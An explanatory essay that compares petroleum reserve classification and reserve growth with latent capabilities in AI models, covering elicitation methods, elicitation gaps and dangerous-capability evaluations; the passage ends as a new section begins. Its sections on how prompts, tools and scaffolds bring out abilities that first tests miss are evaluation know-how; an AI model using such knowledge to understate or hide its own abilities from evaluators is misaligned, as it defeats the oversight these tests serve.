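# Latent AI capabilities and oil reserves: estimating what a model could do but has not yet shown

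## What are reserves, and what is a latent capability?

Oil reserves are the oil that a company expects to extract and sell from fields it has already discovered, using wells and methods it has already planned. Reserves are always smaller than the total amount of oil in the ground, because some oil clings to the rock and some would cost more to extract than a buyer would pay. A latent capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is an ability that the model does not show by default but that testers can bring out with a small, specified effort, such as rewording a request or giving the model a calculator. A first test can therefore show less than the model can do, just as reserves are less than the oil in the ground.

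Petroleum engineers and AI evaluators both have to estimate what they could get out of something they cannot see into. Estimates for known oil fields have usually grown over time, and AI models have often done more than the first tests showed. No published work seems to develop the comparison in full. Whether the comparison is useful depends on how each field defines its terms, and the oil industry's definitions are much more exact.

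### How engineers classify oil

The Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) and six partner societies publish the scheme in common international use, the *Petroleum Resources Management System* (2018), or PRMS. The current text is version 1.03 of the June 2018 revision. SPE's page *Petroleum Reserves and Resources Definitions* still presents the 2018 system as current, although the *Oil and Gas Reserves Committee 2024-2025 Report* (2025) from the Society of Exploration Geophysicists (SEG), a co-sponsor of the system, mentions a revision in progress. The PRMS layout descends from a diagram that the American geologist Vincent McKelvey introduced in 1972. His diagram plots a mineral deposit by how sure geologists are that it exists and by whether anyone could extract it at a profit.

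The PRMS starts from the in-place quantity, which is all the oil that engineers estimate an accumulation (a single body of oil in the rock) holds before production begins. It then sorts that oil along two axes.

The vertical axis is the chance of commerciality, meaning the probability that a company will commit to a project and bring it into commercial production. Reserves are high on this axis. To count as reserves, oil must be discovered, recoverable, commercial and remaining.

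"Discovered" means that at least one well has established, through testing, sampling or logging, that a significant quantity of oil is there. SPE's *Petroleum Resources Management System (PRMS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2022) classifies an undrilled accumulation as undiscovered until a well reaches it, even if wells into many similar ones nearby have succeeded 99% of the time. "Recoverable" means that a defined set of wells and methods can get the oil out. "Commercial" means that the company has a feasible plan, a market, a way to transport the oil, likely finance and approvals, and a firm intention to go ahead, with five years as the usual benchmark for starting. If evaluators put a number on that intention, SPE requires at least a 90% chance of development. "Remaining" excludes oil that has already come up, which is classed separately as production.

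Contingent resources are quantities of oil in known accumulations that a project might recover once some unresolved condition is met. For example, there may be no market yet, the recovery technique may still be under development, or the company may not have approved the plan. Prospective resources are quantities that a future project might recover from accumulations not yet discovered. Quantities are classed as unrecoverable, as of a given date, if no current project can recover them. Better technology or higher prices may move some of this oil into another class, but the rest may never be recovered because of the way the fluids and the rock interact.

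For oil that nobody has found yet, two things have to go right before a company can sell any of it, so the chance of commerciality is a product:

chance of commerciality = chance of discovery × chance of development

The second factor is the chance that a company will develop the accumulation once it has found it. If an undrilled prospect has a 30% chance of holding a significant quantity of oil and a 50% chance of development after a discovery, its chance of commerciality is 15%. For a known field, the chance of commerciality is just the chance of development, because the oil has already been discovered.

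The horizontal axis shows how much oil a project would yield if it went ahead. Engineers give three estimates of this quantity. Actual recovery has at least a 90% chance of meeting or exceeding the low estimate (P90), at least a 50% chance for the best estimate (P50), and at least a 10% chance for the high estimate (P10). P90 is the smallest of the three because smaller quantities are more likely to be recovered, though newcomers often read the labels the other way round. Where the oil qualifies as reserves, the low estimate is also called proved reserves, and the best estimate is the sum of proved and probable reserves.

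SPE keeps the two axes separate because a project that is almost certain to go ahead can still have a wide range of outcomes, and a project with little prospect of approval may have a well-understood yield. It therefore assigns each project, with its whole range of estimates, to a single class. An evaluator may not book the low estimate as reserves and leave the upper part of the same range in contingent resources, or assume a higher oil price for the probable quantity than for the proved one.

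### No reserves without a project

Every recoverable quantity of oil belongs to a project and a date, not to the rock itself. This is the least intuitive feature of the system and probably the most useful one for the comparison with AI. SPE defines a project as an activity or set of activities that links the accumulation to a decision about spending money. Anyone who states how much recoverable oil a field holds therefore has to specify the wells, the method, the forecast of costs and prices, and the date of the estimate. One field can hold oil in several classes at the same time, because several projects at different stages may apply to it.

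Technically recoverable resources are the quantities that a company could produce with current technology and industry practice, whether or not doing so would be commercial. A field can therefore hold a great deal of technically recoverable oil and no reserves. Classifying oil takes judgment. One user asked SPE whether oil that would be profitable only at an unreasonable price, such as $400 a barrel, should count as a contingent resource. The committee agreed that most evaluators would find $400 unreasonable, but asked about $150 in return and left evaluators to defend and disclose their assumptions.

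Other organizations classify oil differently. Oilfield Technology's *Oil and natural gas resource categories reflect varying degrees of certainty* describes the four categories used by the US Energy Information Administration: oil remaining in place, technically recoverable, economically recoverable, and proved. The EIA's annual count of proved reserves includes only oil that is recoverable with reasonable certainty "under existing economic and operating conditions", whereas the PRMS uses a forecast of future conditions. JPT's *OGRC Advancing Global Consistency in Reserves Reporting Through PRMS Training*, an article in the society's own journal, acknowledges that organizations and regions can apply even the PRMS inconsistently, because it is based on principles and needs experienced people to apply them. Reserves estimates still depend on judgment, but careful definitions help evaluators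 who disagree find out what they disagree about.

### One field, worked through

An invented oil field originally held 1,000 million barrels. The company has produced 100 million. The best estimate is that its existing development plan will recover another 300 million, with low and high estimates of 200 million and 420 million. Recovering a further 150 million would require steam injection, which heats thick oil underground so that it flows. Engineers estimate a 40% chance that the company will develop that project. No current project can recover the remaining 450 million.

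| Class (best estimates, million barrels) | Today | If the steam project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Already produced | 100 | 100 |
| Reserves | 300 | 450 |
| Contingent resources | 150 | 0 |
| Unrecoverable | 450 | 450 |
| In place | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The recovery factor is the share of the in-place quantity that the company expects to recover in total. It counts the oil already sold as well as the reserves, so today it is (100 + 300) / 1,000, or 40%. With the low estimate it would be 30%, and with the high estimate 52%. For simplicity, these figures all use an in-place quantity of 1,000, but real estimates also have to allow for error in that number.

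Suppose the company sells 20 million barrels in a year and learns nothing new about the field. Reserves drop to 280 million, production to date rises to 120 million, and the recovery factor stays at 40%. Reserves can therefore fall even if nobody has lowered their estimate of the field's total recovery. For that reason, "reserve growth" means a rise over time in the total recovery expected from fields already discovered, not in the reserves left on a given day.

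The steam project is harder to express in one number. Multiplying its 150 million barrels by its 40% chance of development gives 60 million, which engineers call a risked quantity. Adding that would bring the expected total recovery to 460 million barrels, or 46% of the oil in place. This figure is sensible as an average over many such projects but odd as a forecast for this field, because the best estimate is 40% if the company drops the steam project and 55% if it builds it. SPE therefore requires evaluators to mark contingent quantities as risked or unrisked and to give the percentage they applied.

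To move the 150 million into reserves, the company needs more than optimism about steam. Where a recovery method has a record of routine commercial success, SPE accepts evidence from a similar reservoir. Where it does not, the oil stays in contingent resources until a representative pilot, or an installed part of the project, has produced a favorable response in the reservoir in question. If the pilot succeeds and the company approves the full project, reserves rise to 450 million and the recovery factor to 55%. Nothing underground has changed. The in-place quantity is the same 1,000 million, and the 150 million were there all along. (The pilot would also teach the engineers something about the reservoir, so in practice they would probably revise the 150 as well.)

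Barrels can also be downgraded. A failed pilot could move the steam barrels into the unrecoverable class. A collapse in forecast prices could turn all 300 million barrels of reserves back into contingent resources, even while the wells were still pumping.

Sums across classes and fields also need care. Suppose the undrilled prospect with the 15% chance of commerciality is next door and might yield 200 million barrels. Someone could then announce 650 million barrels of "remaining recoverable resources", made up of 300 million of reserves, 150 million of contingent resources and 200 million of prospective resources. SPE allows that total only if each component is shown beside it, because the three carry very different risks. Adding up the low estimates for several fields gives a total that is too low. If ten independent fields each have a low estimate of 200 million barrels, the estimates sum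 to 2,000 million, but the quantity that the group has a 90% chance of exceeding is larger, because all ten are unlikely to come in low. For the same reason, the sum of the high estimates is too high. The size of both errors depends on how independent the fields are.

### What a model can do and what a test brings out

A language model is a large mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, which produces a base model. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which they reward outputs that score well on some measure. The second International AI Safety Report, quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026),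 finds that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

A model's behavior can also change while its weights stay fixed. A user can reword the prompt, which is the text the model receives, or ask for several answers and keep the best. A programmer can build a scaffold, which is software around the model that supplies tools (such as a web browser or a code interpreter), memory, retries or a procedure for multi-step work. The same model can therefore do quite different things for two users, depending on what each has built around it.

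An evaluation tests a model under stated conditions, usually with a set of scored tasks. Evaluators who worry about dangerous uses care mostly about what a model can do and less about what it tends to do. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, separates skills from propensities in this way and treats a capability evaluation as one that yields an upper bound on the score particular models will achieve. This standard is demanding because an ordinary test result is closer to a lower bound. It shows that the model did at least this well on these tasks when prompted in that way.

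Elicitation is the attempt to get a model to show the most it can do on a task. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual methods: prompts that encourage planning, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several responses, scaffolds, and groups of model instances that criticize one another's work. The institute warns that without such experiments, evaluators may significantly underestimate what skilled or malicious users could get from a model. It also calls elicitation part science and part craft, and says its methods transfer poorly from one model or task to another. Petroleum engineers have a similar difficulty applying recovery methods from one reservoir to another.

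The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what better elicitation of the same model would show. Suppose an evaluator gives a small language model 100 multiplications of two eight-digit numbers and requires immediate answers. The model gets four right. When the evaluator lets the model write and run short programs, it gets 97 right. The weights are the same in both runs, so the elicitation gap is 93 percentage points.

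The interpreter did the multiplying, so the result doesn't show that the model could multiply large numbers all along. The plain test missed the model's ability to recognize when a problem calls for a program and to write a correct one. This distinction hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether a product will get the arithmetic right, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to know what is in the model, and the answer depends on counting the interpreter as part of the method.

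Real experiments raise the same difficulty. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a builder model writes a scaffold for a target model, which is then tested on whether it can follow what different people believe. On one of the study's two platforms, scaffolds from stronger builders raised the target's score by 0.31, while scaffolds the target built for itself raised it by 0.17. The larger gains went with specific design features, such as careful handling of questions that ask for the least likely option and the use of code for predictable sub-problems. The 0.17 is fair evidence of latent ability, since the target supplied the improvement itself. The extra 0.14 is more ambiguous. Some of it may be ability that the target could not organize unaided, and some may be the stronger builder's understanding, written into the scaffold, as the phrase "capability transfer" in the paper's subtitle suggests.

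A change of wording leaves less room for that doubt, because it adds no external components. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) looks at benchmark problems on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Standard prompts masked what the larger models could do on 7.7% of problems. When the models were instructed to be brief, the larger ones did better than the smaller ones on these problems. The share of problems is small, but the intervention was about as simple as elicitation gets, and an evaluator who used only the standard prompt would have ranked the models in the wrong order on them.

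Nobody observes the full elicitation gap. An evaluator can measure the difference between two elicitation methods, but a third might do better still. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) describes the abilities seen so far as an inner region that better elicitation enlarges, with the true boundary somewhere outside it. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation techniques, notes numerous cases in which people have drawn latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after a model's release.

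This is also why the definition of a latent capability needs the words "small" and "stated". With unlimited further training, a developer could teach a model almost anything, and calling all of that latent would make the term meaningless. It is a separate and difficult question how to distinguish an ability that is already present from one that training adds. For now, it is useful to follow the engineers' habit of always giving the method along with the quantity. "This model can solve the task" and "this field has 450 million barrels" are both incomplete without the method.

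### A provisional correspondence

Applying the oil vocabulary to AI extends it beyond the uses its owners intended. In SPE's *Extension of PRMS Principles to Non-Hydrocarbon/Non-Traditional Situations* (2022), the committee in charge of the system does not object to its use for carbon dioxide, helium, lithium in brines and underground heat, among other things, provided that users make clear they are outside the system's scope and involve people who know the other subject. The committee reasons that exploring for, evaluating and extracting these resources is similar to the work on oil, and that the physics is also much the same for substances drawn from underground reservoirs. A language model shares none of that physics, so any similarity has to lie in the logic of estimation, which separates what exists from what a defined method can extract.

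The correspondence in the table below is a proposal to be tested against evidence. The last column gives the most obvious way each pairing may fail.

| Oil term | Proposed AI counterpart (provisional) | Where the pairing may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation, with its in-place quantity | A model with fixed weights | No unit exists for the total ability "in" a model, so a recovery factor has no denominator |
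| Project | A stated elicitation method with a budget: prompt, tools, scaffold or further training | Wells only extract oil; training and tools may add ability |
| Reserves | Abilities that a defined, affordable method reliably brings out | Using an ability does not use it up, so the "remaining" test has no equivalent |
| Contingent resources | Abilities that a known method would probably bring out once someone removes an obstacle, such as cost or an unfinished tool | Nobody has a settled way to estimate the chance of development |
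| Prospective resources | Abilities in areas where nobody has yet tested the model | If the whole model is the accumulation, its discovery has already happened |

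## Why do estimates of known oil fields grow, and when do they shrink?

Estimates for known oil fields have usually risen, so first estimates have tended to be too low. The comparison with AI models is worth testing because early estimates of their capabilities may be too low in the same way. The rise in oil estimates is well documented but uneven. Large fields account for most of it, while estimates for many small fields have fallen and a few famous estimates have collapsed.

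Nobody knows a field's true total recovery until production ends. "Reserve growth" means growth in the estimate of that total, not in the reserves left in the field. For that reason, Thompson, Sorrell and Speirs (2009), in *The Nature and Importance of Reserve Growth*, a review for the UK Energy Research Centre, say the term may be misleading.

### Geology, technology and definitions

Estimated total recovery is the oil in place multiplied by the recovery factor, the share that can be extracted. Thompson and colleagues use this formula to sort the causes of growth. Better geological knowledge raises the estimate of oil in place, better technology raises the recovery factor, and changes of definition raise the published total without affecting either number.

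In the invented field from the previous section, expected recovery was 40% of 1,000 million barrels. If a new well finds a deeper reservoir and the in-place estimate rises to 1,200 million, expected recovery rises from 400 million to 480 million. The steam project would be a technological cause of growth. A definitional cause would be the company switching from publishing its low estimate, a total of 300 million, to publishing its best estimate of 400 million. The published figure would grow by a third without any new information about the field.

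Estimates for fields in the Gulf of Mexico grew mainly because new reservoirs were found inside them, according to a 2007 study by J. D. Grace that Thompson and colleagues summarize. Whether such a find counts as growth depends partly on bookkeeping. Two separate bodies of oil may be recorded as one field that grew or as two discoveries, depending on the definitions in use and the order in which the company drilled them.

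Technology can make estimates of a known field grow. The US Geological Survey fact sheet *The Significance of Field Growth and the Role of Enhanced Oil Recovery* gives the example of the Midway-Sunset field in California, where recovery of thick oil rose suddenly when operators began heating it underground, many years after the field was discovered.

A definitional change can be as simple as merging two entries in a database. Writing in 1999, USGS authors Attanasi, Mast and Root compared two editions of the US government's file of oil and gas fields and found 178 fewer older fields in the later one. When the file's keepers merge a young field into an old neighbor, the young field's oil can look like growth in the old one. The authors did not know how large this effect was.

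Researchers disagree about which cause matters most. In *The Reality of Reserve Growth*, Verma (2007) thinks that enhanced oil recovery, such as steam and carbon dioxide injection, has probably contributed the most. The geologist Jean Laherrère has argued that most of the growth in the United States reflects conservative reporting. Thompson and colleagues consider each cause's contribution uncertain and likely to vary by region and over a field's life. They expect early growth to come more from larger estimates of the oil in place, and later growth more from recovering a larger share of it. Their view seems the safest, since few studies have tried to measure the causes separately.

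### How much have fields grown?

Growth in existing fields accounted for 89% of additions to US proved reserves from 1978 to 1990, according to a 1994 study by Attanasi and Root that Thompson and colleagues cite. Because this often-quoted figure is a share of additions rather than a growth rate, it depends on how much new oil companies were finding as well as on how much old fields grew, and the United States was already heavily explored. In the gas fields of the southern North Sea, by contrast, USGS (2005) found that new discoveries added 28 trillion cubic feet between 1986 and 2001, while growth added 19 trillion.

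Studies that follow groups of fields over time give a better idea of the rate of growth. In the Gulf of Mexico, the estimated size of offshore fields doubled within six years of discovery and quadrupled within 40. *Reserve growth of the world's giant oil fields* (Klett and Schmoker, 2005) covers 186 fields outside the United States and Canada, each with more than 500 million barrels and discovered before 1981. The combined estimate for these fields rose from 617 billion barrels in 1981 to 777 billion in 1996.

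| Fields | Period | Change in estimated total recovery | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US onshore | 25 years | 4.6-fold | Verma |
| Gulf of Mexico, offshore | 40 years from discovery | 4-fold | Thompson and colleagues |
| West Siberia | 25 years | 2-fold | Verma |
| 186 giant fields outside the US and Canada | 1981–1996 | up 26% | Klett and Schmoker |
| UK North Sea, fields above 500 million barrels | 27 years | up about 50% on average | Thompson and colleagues |
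| UK North Sea, smaller fields | 27 years | up about 20% on average | Thompson and colleagues |

These rows are not strictly comparable. US figures use proved reserves, which are low estimates, while the UK figures appear to use best estimates. Some studies count years from discovery and others from first production. Growth also differs because companies' practices differ between regions. Verma attributes the low growth of UK fields to their high development cost, which forced companies to estimate more precisely before investing. For West Siberia, Verma points to different booking rules and a lack of investment. Both explanations imply that growth depends not only on geology but also on how much companies knew at the start and how much they spent afterward.

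Some of the growth in the giant-field study may also reflect unreliable data. Of the 160 billion barrels of growth, 120 billion appeared between 1986 and 1991, with only 11 billion in the five years before and 29 billion in the five years after. Fields in countries belonging to OPEC, the oil exporters' group, supplied 118 billion of the total. It is hard to see why engineers would have learned so much in one five-year period, and reserves figures from some of these countries are notoriously difficult to check. But fields outside OPEC grew by 63%, compared with 22% for those inside it, so doubtful reporting in OPEC countries can't explain all of the growth.

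Averages also hide the many fields whose estimates shrink. Grace followed 934 fields in the Gulf of Mexico from 1975 to 2002. About half grew, a fifth shrank and the rest barely changed. The growing fields were on average six times larger than the shrinking ones and held 80% of the discovered oil and gas. Among 78 fields with only one reservoir, 33 shrank and 18 grew, as expected if growth comes largely from finding more reservoirs. Similarly, in the UK, none of the ten or so largest fields ended up with a lower estimate, but many of the smaller ones discovered after 1980 did.

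### Why best estimates have also grown

Proved reserves are low estimates, so they should grow somewhat as drilling removes doubt, even if nobody finds more oil or improves a technique. A best estimate should be too low only half the time, so engineers with unbiased best estimates would cut them about as often as they raised them.

Schmoker and Klett report in *Estimating Potential Reserve Growth of Known (Discovered) Fields* that estimates for 166 of 223 large oil and gas fields outside the United States grew between 1981 and 1996. That is 74%, compared with the 50% expected if estimates were equally likely to rise or fall. Lawrence Drew, a resource analyst whom Thompson and colleagues quote, said that oil companies keep optimistic, conservative and middling figures, and that "all three sets of numbers are pessimistic".

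Estimates of known oil fields likely grow partly because many published best estimates are more cautious than their label suggests. In the late 2000s, the oil company BP's worldwide total for proved reserves was about the same as the total for proved plus probable reserves from IHS Energy, a data company. The IHS total should have been clearly larger because it also included probable reserves. Either the proved figures were too high, the best estimates were too low, or both, which Thompson and colleagues think is more likely.

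The link between reserves and projects probably matters more. A best estimate can be unbiased for its project and still be too low for the field, because the company may add another project 20 years later. If the steam project goes ahead, the invented field's original estimate of 400 million barrels won't have been a mistake, because it covered only the original project. Revisions of this kind are mostly upward because companies add projects they expect to increase recovery and rarely adopt ones that would reduce it.

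The total can also grow because upward revisions are larger than downward ones. Suppose ten fields each have a best estimate of 100 million barrels, and five turn out to yield 70 million and five 150 million. Engineers have cut as many estimates as they have raised, but the total has grown from 1,000 million to 1,100 million. Field sizes tend to be skewed in this way, with a few outcomes far above the middle. Skew can't explain why the estimates for three-quarters of individual fields grew.

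Oil prices, technology and reporting habits also affect many fields at once, so revisions to their estimates are correlated. A long period of improving technology could raise most estimates together, and a bad period could lower them. Best estimates have tended to rise, but this is not guaranteed. Figures from the consultancy Rystad Energy, in Oil & Gas Online's *Discovered, Recoverable Oil Resources Increased By 5 Billion Barrels*, show that revisions in 2024 lowered the world's proved and probable reserves by 10 billion barrels while raising contingent resources by 30.6 billion.

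### Turning a field's age into a multiplier

Forecasters who want to allow for growth usually build a growth function, which predicts a field's future size from its present size and its age. J. R. Arrington published the basic method in 1960. The forecaster takes every field that passed from one age to the next during the years for which data exist and calculates:

annual growth factor at age n = total estimated size at age n + 1 ÷ total estimated size at age n

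Each annual growth factor is a ratio with the same fields in its numerator and denominator. Multiplying the annual factors up to a given age gives a cumulative factor, which is a field's expected size at that age as a multiple of its first estimate. To project a field's growth over the next 30 years, the forecaster divides the cumulative factor for its age in 30 years by the cumulative factor for its age today.

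Suppose a growth function has cumulative factors of 2.5 at age 10, 4.0 at age 40 and 4.8 at age 70. A 10-year-old field with an estimate of 200 million barrels has a multiplier of 4.0 / 2.5, or 1.6, so its forecast for age 40 is 320 million. A 40-year-old field with the same estimate has a multiplier of 4.8 / 4.0, or 1.2, so its forecast for age 70 is 240 million. Age is a proxy for the drilling, water injection and experience that usually accumulate as a field gets older, which are much harder for forecasters to measure.

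Growth functions for US onshore oil reach about ten times the first estimate after 90 years, but no researcher observed a set of fields grow tenfold. Attanasi and colleagues explain that the data usually cover only 6 to 15 years, and that the growth factor for ages 4 to 5 may come from entirely different fields than the factor for ages 19 to 20. The 90-year curve therefore combines the early growth of recent discoveries with the late growth of very old ones. If modern seismic surveys make first estimates more accurate, today's new fields may never grow as older fields did. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of gas fields in the Gulf of Mexico that found a shift to slower growth after 1987, when three-dimensional surveys became more common.

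Small choices in building a growth function have large effects on its forecasts. In 2003 the USGS geologist Timothy Klett applied eight growth functions to the same 1996 file of US fields and got widely different forecasts for the next 30 and 80 years. The lowest forecasts came from a federal offshore function that gave older fields small multipliers and assumed no growth after age 50. The highest forecasts came from functions whose source data included strong growth in very young and very old fields. Forecasters multiply annual factors together, so a small difference that persists for decades becomes a large one.

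Attanasi and colleagues calibrated their function on data from 1977 to 1991, then compared its projections with actual growth from 1992 to 1996. Oil growth was about 2.1 billion barrels, or 33%, below the projection, and gas growth was 25% above it. The function had no price term, and oil prices were well below their 1991 level for the whole period while gas prices were mostly higher, so companies had less reason to improve oil recovery and more reason to improve gas recovery. Regional projections did worse than national ones. Oil growth exceeded the projection by 0.7 billion barrels on the Gulf Coast and fell short by 1.2 billion in West Texas and eastern New Mexico.

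Growth functions can be useful for large groups of fields, over short periods, in conditions like those of the past, but they are much less useful for a single field. A similar multiplier for AI models would have the same limits.

### Recording growth in the right year

An early US forecast greatly underestimated new oil and gas discoveries because it left out the growth of known fields, as Drew and a colleague found when they reviewed it in 1992. The forecasters had projected future discoveries from the estimated sizes of known fields, and within ten years those estimates had doubled. Recent finds had looked small partly because nobody had finished measuring them, and the forecasters had assumed that future finds would be small too.

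A similar problem affects any chart of discoveries over time. Suppose a company finds a field in 1970 and estimates that it will yield 200 million barrels in total, then raises the estimate to 500 million in 1995. An analyst can record the extra 300 million barrels in 1995 or backdate them to 1970. BP's public statistics use the year of revision, because the oil was not available as reserves until then. IHS Energy backdates, because the oil was in a field found in 1970.

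Both practices are defensible. With current dating, additions to reserves can look healthy for years while companies find few new fields. Backdating shows more accurately what explorers found and when, but it makes recent years look poor because recent fields have had little time to grow. The consultancy IHS Markit initially estimated 2019 discoveries at 13.5 billion barrels of oil equivalent, a unit that converts gas to oil by energy content. Energy Voice reports that the figure later rose to 19.4 billion, an increase of 44%. Anyone who compared the initial estimate with backdated figures for the 1990s would have exaggerated the decline in exploration.

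Backdating also lets analysts separate reserve growth from new discoveries, provided they keep the old editions. Thompson and colleagues compared the totals in the 2000 and 2007 editions of the IHS database for fields discovered before the end of 2000. Outside the United States, the estimates for these fields grew by 13.9% in seven years, though Saudi Arabia and Iran, where the data are hard to verify, accounted for more than half of worldwide reserve growth.

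### The forecast for 1995 to 2025

The USGS first included reserve growth in a world assessment in 2000. It expected fields outside the United States to add 612 billion barrels of oil between the end of 1995 and 2025, a 44% increase on the known total of 1,398 billion.

Schmoker and Klett, who described the method, did not have good enough data to build a growth function for the world, so they used one from the lower 48 US states. They worked out the age of each of 13,618 fields, applied the matching US multiplier and added up the results. To express uncertainty, they used a symmetrical triangular distribution that peaked at their estimate of 612 billion barrels, with a minimum of zero and a maximum of 1,224 billion. This gave a 95% chance of at least 192 billion barrels and a 5% chance of at least 1,031 billion. The minimum of zero was an assumption that ruled out an overall shrinkage of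 the world's fields.

Critics called the forecast wildly optimistic. Their best argument was that the US function described how proved reserves grow, whereas most of the foreign figures were best estimates, which should have less room to rise. Schmoker and Klett had acknowledged this risk, along with the possibility that some countries overstated their reserves. They also said the forecast might be too low, for example because foreign fields might be less developed than US fields of the same age, or because future technology might be better.

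Early results supported the USGS forecast of growth in known fields. Klett, Gautier and Ahlbrandt (2005), in *An evaluation of the U.S. Geological Survey World Petroleum Assessment 2000*, found that 28% of the forecast growth in oil and slightly more than half of that in gas had appeared in the first 27% of the period. The forecast for undiscovered fields did much worse, with only about 11% of the expected oil found in that time.

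The agreement on oil is impressive but weaker than it looks. A separate industry study found 465 billion barrels of apparent growth worldwide from 1995 to 2003 and attributed only 175 billion to growth in the usual sense. The rest came from new and revised data, such as fields the databases had left out. Thompson and colleagues also point out that the USGS's errors could have canceled out. An American growth rate applied to Saudi fields might be wrong in several ways and still give a reasonable world total.

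The favorable evaluation covers about the first third of the 30-year forecast period, which ended in 2025. Nobody seems to have published a review of the full period. Such a review would have to define success, because Schmoker and Klett said they were estimating how much oil could be added to reserves, not predicting how much would be. It would also need consistent field-level data, which are expensive and confidential for most of the world.

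### From averages to individual accumulations

By 2011 the USGS had changed its method. *New U.S. Geological Survey Method for the Assessment of Reserve Growth* (Klett, Attanasi and colleagues, 2011) explains that estimates for most oil accumulations grow quickly at first and then slow down. Estimates for accumulations above 500 million barrels, many of them in California and Texas, instead grow faster when the accumulations are old. Averaging these with the rest overstates the growth of ordinary old fields, but leaving them out misses a large part of the total.

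The USGS now studies the largest contributors to growth individually and still uses growth functions for the rest. For each large accumulation, assessors estimate ranges for the in-place quantity and the recovery factor, and they must justify both with maps, production history and a description of current practice. A computer then draws a value from each range, multiplies the two and subtracts the recovery the operator has already reported, repeating this 50,000 times.

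The operator of the invented field reports 400 million barrels. One draw might combine 1,000 million barrels in place with a recovery factor of 50%, giving growth of 100 million. Another might combine 900 million with 42%, giving a loss of 22 million. Unlike the triangle in the 2000 forecast, this method allows a field to shrink. It also makes the assessor's beliefs about the field explicit, so rather than argue about whether Saudi Arabia resembles Texas, a critic can dispute the recovery factor.

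U.S. Department of the Interior's *USGS Releases U.S. Oil & Gas Reserve Growth Estimates* (2012) gives the first national estimate of 32 billion barrels of expected further growth in US oil, including 20 billion in the Alaska and Pacific region. The assessors considered only conventional fields and did not assess whether the extra oil would be profitable. The new method still requires judgment. Klett and colleagues found that the older statistical methods had predicted volumes accurately over a five-year test, but those methods' forecasts began to diverge from one another over longer periods, where knowledge of particular fields should help most.

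### Shell and the Monterey shale

In January 2004 the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell cut its proved reserves by 3.9 billion barrels of oil equivalent, or 20%, the Oil & Gas Journal reported, and further cuts followed. In its complaint against the company, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) put the total at 4.47 billion barrels, about 23% of the proved reserves Shell had reported for the end of 2002.

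Shell had put the barrels in too high a class under a definition that had not changed. Thompson and colleagues present the case as an example of a definitional change, which is right only in the sense that no oil disappeared from the ground. SEC rules, like the EIA's annual count, required "reasonable certainty" of recovery, and the SEC alleged that the barrels had never met that standard. The SEC (2004) announced a settlement that included a $120 million penalty and an order finding violations of antifraud law. Lorenzetti (2004), in *US, UK regulators confirm Shell reserves settlement; investigations linger*, reports that Shell had also overstated its future cash flows by $6.6 billion.

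The estimate for the Monterey shale, a rock formation in California, fell by a far larger percentage. In 2014 the EIA lowered its estimate of technically recoverable oil there from 13.7 billion barrels to 600 million, a drop of 96%. The agency confirmed the revision to ABC News, according to Farnham (2014). The estimate had once been 15.4 billion barrels.

The original 2011 estimate broadly assumed that the Monterey's oil was as easy to recover as oil in other shale formations, according to the EIA's explanation, which Legal Planet's *Feds Downgrade Monterey Shale Oil Reserves by 95.6%* (2014) quotes from the Los Angeles Times. The oil turned out to be harder to recover. Before the EIA revised the estimate, an analyst named Hughes had found that existing wells in the Monterey produced much less than it assumed, as Resilience's *What Happened to My 13 Billion Barrels?* describes. Resilience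 campaigns on energy issues, but the EIA's revision supports it on this point.

*California Oil Deposit Is Far Smaller Than Predicted* (Gold, 2014), published in the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials still believed the formation held an enormous amount of oil. The estimate of how much of it existing technology could extract had fallen sharply. Gold's headline confuses these two quantities, and Legal Planet's headline wrongly calls the 13.7 billion barrels of technically recoverable oil "reserves".

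Scientific American's *Friday Factoid* notes that the EIA raised its forecast of output for 2010 to 2040 from 14,000 barrels a day to 57,000, even as it cut its estimate of recoverable oil. Over 30 years, the old rate comes to about 150 million barrels, or roughly 1% of the old estimate of 13.7 billion. The new rate comes to about 620 million, close to the entire new estimate. Apparently the EIA's forecasters had never expected companies to extract more than a small fraction of the old estimate by 2040.

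### What separated growth from collapse

Most of the estimates that grew were for large fields already in production. Engineers had wells in the reservoir, based their estimates on methods they knew would work there, and often used a cautious definition of reserves. When they were wrong, they had usually left something out, such as a deeper reservoir or a later steam project. The Monterey estimate, by contrast, assumed success across a whole formation based on wells elsewhere, so local drilling could lower it much further. Shell had real fields but claimed more certainty than its evidence supported.

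Recent revisions to the world total fit this explanation. Rystad Energy's *Discovered, recoverable oil resources increased by 5 billion barrels* reports that the largest change of the past decade was a cut of 456 billion barrels to the estimate of undiscovered oil, partly because shale projects outside the Americas had failed.

An estimate based on analogy can still be accurate. The USGS forecast of 2000 applied American experience to the whole world and was close to the actual figures after eight years. It covered thousands of fields, so errors could offset one another, and all of those fields already had discovery wells. The Monterey estimate applied one borrowed assumption to a single formation, so nothing could offset the error.

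Estimates also change with prices, even when the evidence about the rock is good. The EIA reports that the proved reserves of large listed oil and gas companies fell by 9% in 2020, mainly because of the economic effects of the COVID-19 pandemic, and rose by 9% in 2021. Those figures also include the effects of production and purchases, so they don't measure reserve growth alone. But such large changes in opposite directions, each within a year, have little to do with what engineers had learned about the rock.

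## How can a capability already present be told from one that must be taught?

An oil well can only bring up oil that is already in the rock, but training can either draw out an ability that a model already has or create one that it lacks. Test scores before and after training may look the same in both cases. The comparison with oil reserves depends on telling these cases apart, because an estimate made before training was too low only if the model already had the ability.

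The difference also matters for safety. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that people with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a latent ability. Teaching a missing ability takes more information, and the amount is more predictable.

### What training can do with a random network

Unlimited training could teach a network almost anything, so anyone who says an ability was "already there" has to limit how much training they allow. An experiment with untrained networks shows why this limit is necessary.

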